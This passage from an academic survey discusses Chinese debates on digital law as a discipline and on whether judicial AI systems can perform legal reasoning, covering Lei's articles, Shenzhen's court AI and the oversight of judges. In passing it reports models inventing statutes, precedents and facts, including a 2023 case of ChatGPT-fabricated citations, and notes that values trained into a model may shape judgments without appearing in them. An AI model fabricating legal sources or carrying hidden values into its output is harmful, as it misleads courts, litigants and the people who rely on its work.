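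Other supporters want to give the discipline concepts of its own. Zheng Zhihang argues in *当代中国数字法学的自主性构建* (2024) that scholars should begin by extracting categories and putting them in order. Some of these categories would continue or extend those of modern law, and others would come from digital practice. In *数字法学形构的法理学进路* (2024), Jiang He makes digital rights the cornerstone and builds the rest with the methods of legal doctrine. Mei Xiaying argues in *复杂系统与智能涌现* (2024) that the old ways of thinking are the obstacle, because lawyers still take systems apart and separate subjects from objects, and so miss how a digital system behaves as a whole. Mei would borrow from complex systems theory instead.

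Peng Chengxin makes a more modest proposal in *领域法学视野下的数字法问题* (2024), treating digital law as "domain" jurisprudence, which complements the branches of law without replacing them. It draws on the various branches to address a single area of life. For personal information, for example, civil law lets the victim sue, administrative law lets a regulator impose penalties, and criminal law punishes the worst cases.

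Song Weizhi, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, rejects the whole idea of digital law in *数字法学真的来了吗?* (2024). Song argues that digital law has no clear field of problems, because its problems are fundamentally technical and an improved version of existing legal theory can explain them. Song says it also lacks its own theory, since it has not gone beyond the traditional theory of power or produced a new one about technology. Song concludes that "digital law" is a vague label for situations in which people use technology. On this view, the arrival of a digital society does not require legal research to become digital law.

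Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue answer part of this in *论数字法学研究范式的转向* (2024) by arguing that research on digital law has always centred on legal relationships and uses technical knowledge only as evidence. This defends the work as proper legal research, but it also makes digital law look more like the rest of law, which is roughly Song's view.

Sun Jianwei defends the discipline more directly. Sun argues that a discipline needs a set of problems, a body of knowledge, and organisations that produce and teach it, and that digital law has all of these, including master's and doctoral programmes. Sun adds that it is circular to demand a mature theory before a discipline may exist, because disciplines mature only after someone has founded them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to close the programmes, but it does not quite meet Song's objection about theory, because a university can set up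 a department for a subject that has no distinctive concepts.

The surveys by supporters are rather critical. Sun complains that many authors take each new technology, list its risks and propose remedies, often by stitching together what others wrote about the previous technology. The influential theories, such as "code is law", still come from abroad. Sun quotes Lei's 2024 article to support the point that original concepts are lacking. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang distinguish research that uses technology as a tool, research that studies the legal problems it causes, and research that would rebuild legal science on a digital basis. They find that most Chinese work is of the first two kinds and will probably remain so for a long time. He Songwei, of Jilin University, warns in *领域法学的理论反思与证成* (2025) against calling such domains independent disciplines before they have their own way of doing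 research. He Songwei objects to the "false prosperity" of new disciplines, not to the research itself.

Lei's 2024 article argues briefly that legal science in the age of new technology is more than a technology-based domain, whether called data law, computational law or digital law, because every branch has to respond. Lei also says that the rule of law is going through a generational change, a view close to Ma's, and uses Ma's contrasts to explain it, but does not call the result digital law. Later in 2024, Lei and Sun Guanhao raised a practical difficulty in *数字法学学科定位问题再探讨*, which Sun Jianwei quotes. Digital law is an umbrella term for AI law, internet law and data law, so anyone who wants to make it an independent branch has to explain how it relates to them. This sets a condition for supporters but does not reject their proposal.

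On this evidence, Lei agrees with Song Weizhi that the work belongs in legal theory and the existing branches, but is less sure that the existing concepts will be enough. Lei's main evidence for that doubt in the 2024 article is the juridical act. Whether or not digital law becomes a discipline, contract lawyers will have to decide how to treat declarations made without a will.

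## Whether AI can take over judicial reasoning: the articles of 2025 and 2026

A judgment is a declaration too, and in China AI may now have drafted part of it. On 28 June 2024, Shenzhen's courts launched an AI system to assist their judges, and by June 2026 they had used it in more than 600,000 cases, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025), Zheng Xi of Beijing Foreign Studies University lists other systems in Shanghai, Beijing, Jiangsu, Hebei and Chongqing. A district court in Zhuhai has trained its own model.

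Officially, these systems only assist. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, warned the National People's Congress in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could make judgments less fair, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). In its report that month, the court also laid down that only a judge can bear responsibility for a decision, as Chen Bing and Xu Qidi of Nankai University note in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026). Lei's two recent articles address the more basic question of whether what these systems do is legal reasoning at all.

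### Prediction and argument

Large language models seem to make legal methodology superfluous. If a system can generate a plausible judgment from the case file, it is not obvious why a judge still needs to know how to interpret a statute. In the abstract of the November 2025 article, which appeared in *The Jurist* (法学家), Lei replies as follows:

1. Judicial AI finds statistical regularities in past judgments and uses them to predict, or generate, the data for the present case.
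2. Processing the data of judgments is not the same as judging, and computation is not the same as reasoning or argument.
3. Judging is an activity of giving reasons. As long as courts hold on to this, legal methodology ought to keep its place.
4. Algorithms also cannot in fact do the work, either in finding the facts or in applying the law.
5. Digital technology has still changed where legal methodology gets its information and how lawyers use it, so algorithms and methods should strengthen each other.

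The scooter case shows the difference between computation and argument. Suppose nine out of ten courts have kept electric scooters out of parks. A system that has learned this can predict the next decision fairly well, but the figure doesn't justify calling a scooter a vehicle. That takes an argument from the rule's wording, its purpose or other statutes, and the one court that allowed the scooter may have had the better argument.

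Lei's description does not fit every legal AI system. In *法律人工智能新范式* (2024), Yu Chengfeng of Beihang University distinguishes systems that reason from rules programmers write as symbols from systems that learn from data. A rule-based system can carry out the deduction in the scooter case perfectly, but only after a programmer has specified whether scooters are vehicles. A language model can supply that premise itself, and even an argument for it. Lei's objection to language models must be that a premise obtained from patterns in old judgments does not come from reasoning.

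This is not quite enough, because prediction is how developers train a language model and does not establish what the trained model can do. Legal texts contain arguments as well as verdicts, so a model that predicts them well learns to continue arguments. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which goes beyond imitating past texts. One has to examine what a model produces to decide whether it can reason about law.

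### Facts, interpretation and gaps

Lei claims that algorithms cannot do a judge's work on either the facts or the law. Lei holds that they cannot properly construct the facts of a case from the evidence, because their cognitive abilities are limited and they perform poorly where the judge has room for evaluation.

Li Zheng, also of CUPL, had described the difficulties in more detail in *人工智能与事实认定*. A system has to turn the evidence into data, combine the data, and then state a conclusion that people can understand, and Li found problems at each stage. Evidence comes in ordinary language, which is hard to convert into structured data. The system combines the data mainly by probability, whereas a court wants to know what caused what. It is also unclear how a machine could come to believe a version of events, as a judge has to. Li thought that training on small amounts of data might gradually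 overcome these problems.

The language problem has shrunk a great deal since then because language models can process ordinary prose. Yang Zhiwen raises another problem in *数字司法的法律推理困境及其法理因应*, arguing that the legal construction of facts cannot be turned into data. A witness statement does not come labelled "weapon" or "vehicle". The judge keeps possible rules in mind when describing what happened, and may look for more evidence once it is clear which rule matters. A model given a finished file receives the result of that work. A court could allow the model's output to include requests for more evidence, so this limit depends partly on how courts use the model.

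On law, Lei holds that algorithms cannot replace creative interpretation and cannot do "real" gap-filling or correction of the law. Correction here presumably means departing from a rule whose wording covers a case it should not, as with the ambulance in the park. This part of the argument looks weaker. Chen and Xu report that ChatGPT can pass the American bar exam and that a Chinese model, Faguan (法观), has passed China's national legal qualification exam. They add that exam marks are not the same as professional competence, which is fair, since an exam question supplies the facts and usually has an agreed answer.

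Eric Posner of the University of Chicago compared AI judges with human ones in a 2026 lecture. AI produces polished, coherent opinions that can be hard to tell from those of human judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. These opinions may still be wrong, but if lawyers cannot easily tell them from human ones, anyone who says that models cannot interpret creatively has to explain what human opinions contain that AI opinions lack.

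Much therefore depends on what "real" gap-filling means. A language model can write out every step of Lei's 2009 procedure for filling a gap in the law, from finding comparable rules to weighing the principles behind them, and lawyers can check whether it does so well. If "real" gap-filling means doing this well, Lei's claim can be tested and may already be out of date. If it means that only a judge's decision can fill a gap, better models make no difference to the claim, which is then no longer about what algorithms can do.

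Lei's point about room for evaluation has a similar difficulty, because judges, like models, have no objective way to determine how serious a harm is or how much a principle weighs. Lei admitted this about judges in 2009 when discussing the values in the weight formula.

Models make some mistakes that judges rarely make. Chen and Xu warn that models may invent statutes, precedents and facts, or answer confidently where the evidence conflicts. Their example is a 2023 case in which a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. This is a good reason to check a model's work, but invented citations are among the easier errors to find.

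### Corpus linguistics

Lei's one definite concession to technology is that corpus linguistics, the study of how people use words in large collections of text, can help with legal interpretation. In the scooter case, a search of newspapers could show how often writers call an electric scooter a vehicle. That would be better evidence of ordinary meaning than a judge's own sense of the language. It would not settle the case, because the purpose of the park rule may require a narrower or wider meaning than the ordinary one.

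In *法律解释的算法驱动及其应用规范* (2025), Wen Rong goes further and argues that the grounds for an interpretation are to some extent computable. In Wen's view, algorithms could find types of argument in legal texts, experiments and network analysis could provide evidence even for value judgments, and the weight formula could help compare competing interpretations. Wen still treats algorithms as an optional tool, which should be simple, transparent, coherent and subordinate to the lawyer's argument. Lei has defended the same formula, so Lei can hardly object to calculation itself, only to calculation that replaces the reasons for the numbers.

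Lei also wants methods to strengthen algorithms, though how they would do so is less obvious. Legal doctrine might make AI assistants harder to manipulate. *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models* (Hermstrüwer, 2026) describes experiments on bias from such assistants, which are also indirectly relevant to whether doctrinal constraints leave the parties less room for manipulation. If they do, doctrine would be useful to engineers as well as judges.

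### If a model gives good reasons

Lei's normative argument, that judging means giving reasons, does not depend on how good the models are, and it fulfils the aim stated in the article's title. Courts still need legal methodology to tell good legal reasons from bad ones, whoever or whatever wrote them. An appeal court reading a machine's judgment about the scooter would still ask what supports the premise that a scooter is a vehicle.

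But the argument does not show that a human must write the judgment. Lei's earlier work makes this harder to show, because it separates the justification of a decision from what went on in the judge's mind. By that standard, a judgment with a valid deduction and well-supported premises is justified even if a computer calculated every word. The claim that computation is not argument may be true of how the text was produced, but under Lei's theory that does not matter for justification.

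One reply is that reasons must be sincere. *XAI背景下司法人工智能的可解释性义务研究*, an article on the duty to make judicial AI explainable, distinguishes subjective candour, which considers the judge's state of mind, from objective candour, which does not. Tools that explain a system's output afterwards fail the subjective test, because the explanation may not match what produced the result. The article therefore favours systems that are interpretable from the start for the key parts of a judgment. This is a sensible demand on engineers, but human judges sometimes decide on a hunch and find the reasons afterwards. Lei would have to condemn them too, which would make the judge's psychology relevant again, although the theory of justification excludes it.

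*On the Behavioral Structure of Legal Reasoning* (2025) instead treats legal reasoning as conduct with a psychological and a physical side, which neither formal logic nor mental activity fully describes. On such a view, producing a good text would not be enough to count as legal reasoning. Anyone who holds this view would still have to explain which conduct is missing when a machine produces the text, and why the parties should care.

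Authority seems to provide a better reply. Chen and Xu argue that a judgment is an exercise of state power, so its legitimacy comes from an authorised person, a lawful procedure, public reasons and accountability as well as from a correct result. Posner reaches a similar view by considering cases with evenly balanced arguments, in which he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

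Lei, who classes judgments as norms, could give this reply, because norms in Kelsen's theory need an authorised maker. Chinese law currently authorises judges, but a legislature could change that, so the argument from authority also needs a reason why the legislature should not. Accountability is the obvious reason, since a litigant can appeal against a machine's decision but cannot hold the machine to account. Yang Zhiwen offers another, that judging is a dialogue in which the premises must remain open to dispute. A model can answer objections too, so Yang's point is strongest where a court presents the model's output as settled.

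Gao Shang, Lei's colleague at CUPL, argues in *赋能还是解构* (2024) that digital tools help judges give reasons in form but dissolve reason-giving in substance. Gao points out that designers can hardly foresee every legal question, so someone has to weigh the considerations in the individual case. This argument works well against systems whose designers write the answers in advance, but less well against language models, which can respond to cases that nobody foresaw.

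### Functionalism and normativism

All this assumes that courts want to keep treating judging as the giving of reasons, but not everyone thinks that giving reasons is a court's main purpose. In *数字司法的方法论立场* (2026), published in *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊), Lei calls the two sides functionalism and normativism. Functionalists see law as an instrument and judging as a kind of social governance, and they evaluate it by its results. Normativists see judging as the application of law, hold that judges must decide according to law, and put rights first.

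The dispute is older than judicial AI. Ai Jiahui writes that social-science scholars of law have argued over the past decade or so that courts can hardly decide according to law in practice, and should give up the idea or at least narrow it. Lei's 2019 criticism of consequentialism is part of the same dispute. AI adds to it because a system that is fast, cheap and consistent does well by functionalist standards even if it never reasons.

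Lei finds three tensions between the two positions in digital justice. The first is between computation and reason-giving, the subject of the 2025 article. The second is between efficiency and fairness, which Lei regards as a classic problem in digital form. The third is that technology can give people new powers but can also divert power from its proper purpose.

Supporters of digital courts argue that courts can become more efficient without becoming less fair. Jia Yu, then head of Shanghai's High People's Court, makes efficiency and fairness together the central aim of *论数字法院* (2024). In Jia's scheme, court staff break a type of case down into data, build a model from it and embed the model in the court's work. The models then continuously check the quality of cases and flag risks. Zheng Yushuang, another legal theorist at CUPL, argues in *人工智能嵌入法治* (2024) that collaboration between people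 and machines is the best prospect for the courts and can make them fairer.

Ma Changshan, the advocate of digital law, is more cautious about courts than about legal scholarship. In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, he argues that AI can promote formal justice but will hardly achieve substantive justice in complex cases. This suggests dividing the work by type of case. So (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* that Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, has suggested that people may come to prefer AI for minor disputes. For someone with a small claim and no lawyer, a quick decision by a machine may be fairer than a human decision that comes too late or costs too much. A normativist could accept this, as long as the person chooses it and can still take the case to a judge.

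Researchers have begun to study whether people would choose AI judgments. In August 2026, Lin Xifen and Fu Zhangyi published a questionnaire study in *Academic Monthly* on how trust in the courts affects acceptance of AI judgments. Fujita and Watamura (2026) concluded that acceptance also depends on psychological features of the dispute, which earlier research had overlooked. Zhang and Xu (2025), of Yunnan University, describe a gap between the high technical consistency of language models and their social acceptance. Such findings matter more to a functionalist, who counts acceptance among the results, than to Lei, for whom a judgment without good reasons would be bad even if it were popular.

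### Who gains power

China's existing systems provide the most evidence on the third tension. Jia Yu's first principle for digital courts is that the judge's position must not change, yet the continuous checking Jia recommends changes the judge's working conditions considerably. In *被敞视的法官*, Fan Chuanming of Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes how digital systems let court managers follow a case at every stage, where they used to supervise mostly before or after it. Fan compares the result to a panopticon, a prison in which the guards can always see the inmates. Judges under this pressure tend towards standardised decisions.

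A judge can therefore keep full legal responsibility while losing some of the freedom to depart from what the system classifies as normal. In Lei's theory, likeness to an earlier case is only a prima facie reason, but a judge who expects a warning for every unusual decision has a motive to treat that likeness as conclusive.

Technology companies also gain influence. Zheng Xi argues that besides building and maintaining the systems, they process the courts' data, control parts of the procedure and in effect take part in judging. Zheng wants to limit and supervise their role.

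The state can also shape the values in a model. According to Sprick (2026) in *Judging by Algorithm*, the Supreme People's Court launched a language model called Faxin in November 2024 and trained it partly to uphold the "Socialist Core Values". Chinese courts already have to apply these values in their reasoning, but a judge who relies on them in a judgment does so openly, and the parties can dispute how they apply. Values a model learns in training may affect a judgment it drafts without appearing in the text.

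Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposes making such values explicit. Ji argues in *人工智能时代的法律议论* that judicial AI makes decisions more uniform and predictable, but may empty legal argument of substance and encourage algorithmic discrimination. Ji therefore wants lawyers to help build the systems, starting with the general clauses of statutes and the rules about rules. They would catalogue the points that legal arguments depend on and assign weights to the values involved.

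Of the rival proposals, Ji's comes closest to Lei's theory, because the weight formula also makes values explicit by giving them numbers. But in Lei's account, the court sets these numbers when it decides the particular case, and gives reasons for them. Ji also wants to include the concrete context, but any weights built into the system in advance will be someone's judgment about cases that have not yet happened.

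### The base and the tool

In the 2026 article, Lei proposes combining the two positions, with normativism as the base and functionalism as the tool, and calls for responsible innovation that protects the core values of the rule of law. In practice, this is close to the official rule that AI assists and judges decide. It can also be compatible with enthusiasm for the existing systems. Zhang Linghan, who heads CUPL's institute for AI law, called Shenzhen's judicial AI a global benchmark in September 2026, according to 小莉帮忙's *深圳司法AI智能成为全球标杆样板* (2026). This was at the launch of a white paper on the Shenzhen system, where some praise was to be expected. The same account also credits the courts with experience in protecting the position of the parties.

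The formula is easy to agree with because it leaves open the hard question of when a tool has begun to decide. Chen and Xu offer a more definite test, based on how the output is used and what legal effect it has. They reject the usual rule that machines may do clerical work but not judgment, because sorting cases and summarising evidence already affect how a judge sees a dispute. Under their test, AI may search, summarise, warn and propose, but its output must never be the only or decisive basis for a judgment. The judge must do more than sign the machine's conclusion, and must be able to understand what it rests on, check the important facts and rules, and reject it.

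Even this test is hard to apply. A system might list the rule on bicycles first and the rule on cars far below it when a judge searches for rules similar to the scooter case. The judge might read only the first few results, yet weigh the principles carefully and write every word of the judgment. The system would still have had a large part in the outcome, because its ranking determined the comparison. Yang Zhiwen's proposed procedure for objecting to findings of similarity would help here if the court told the parties which cases and rules the system showed the judge, and in what order.
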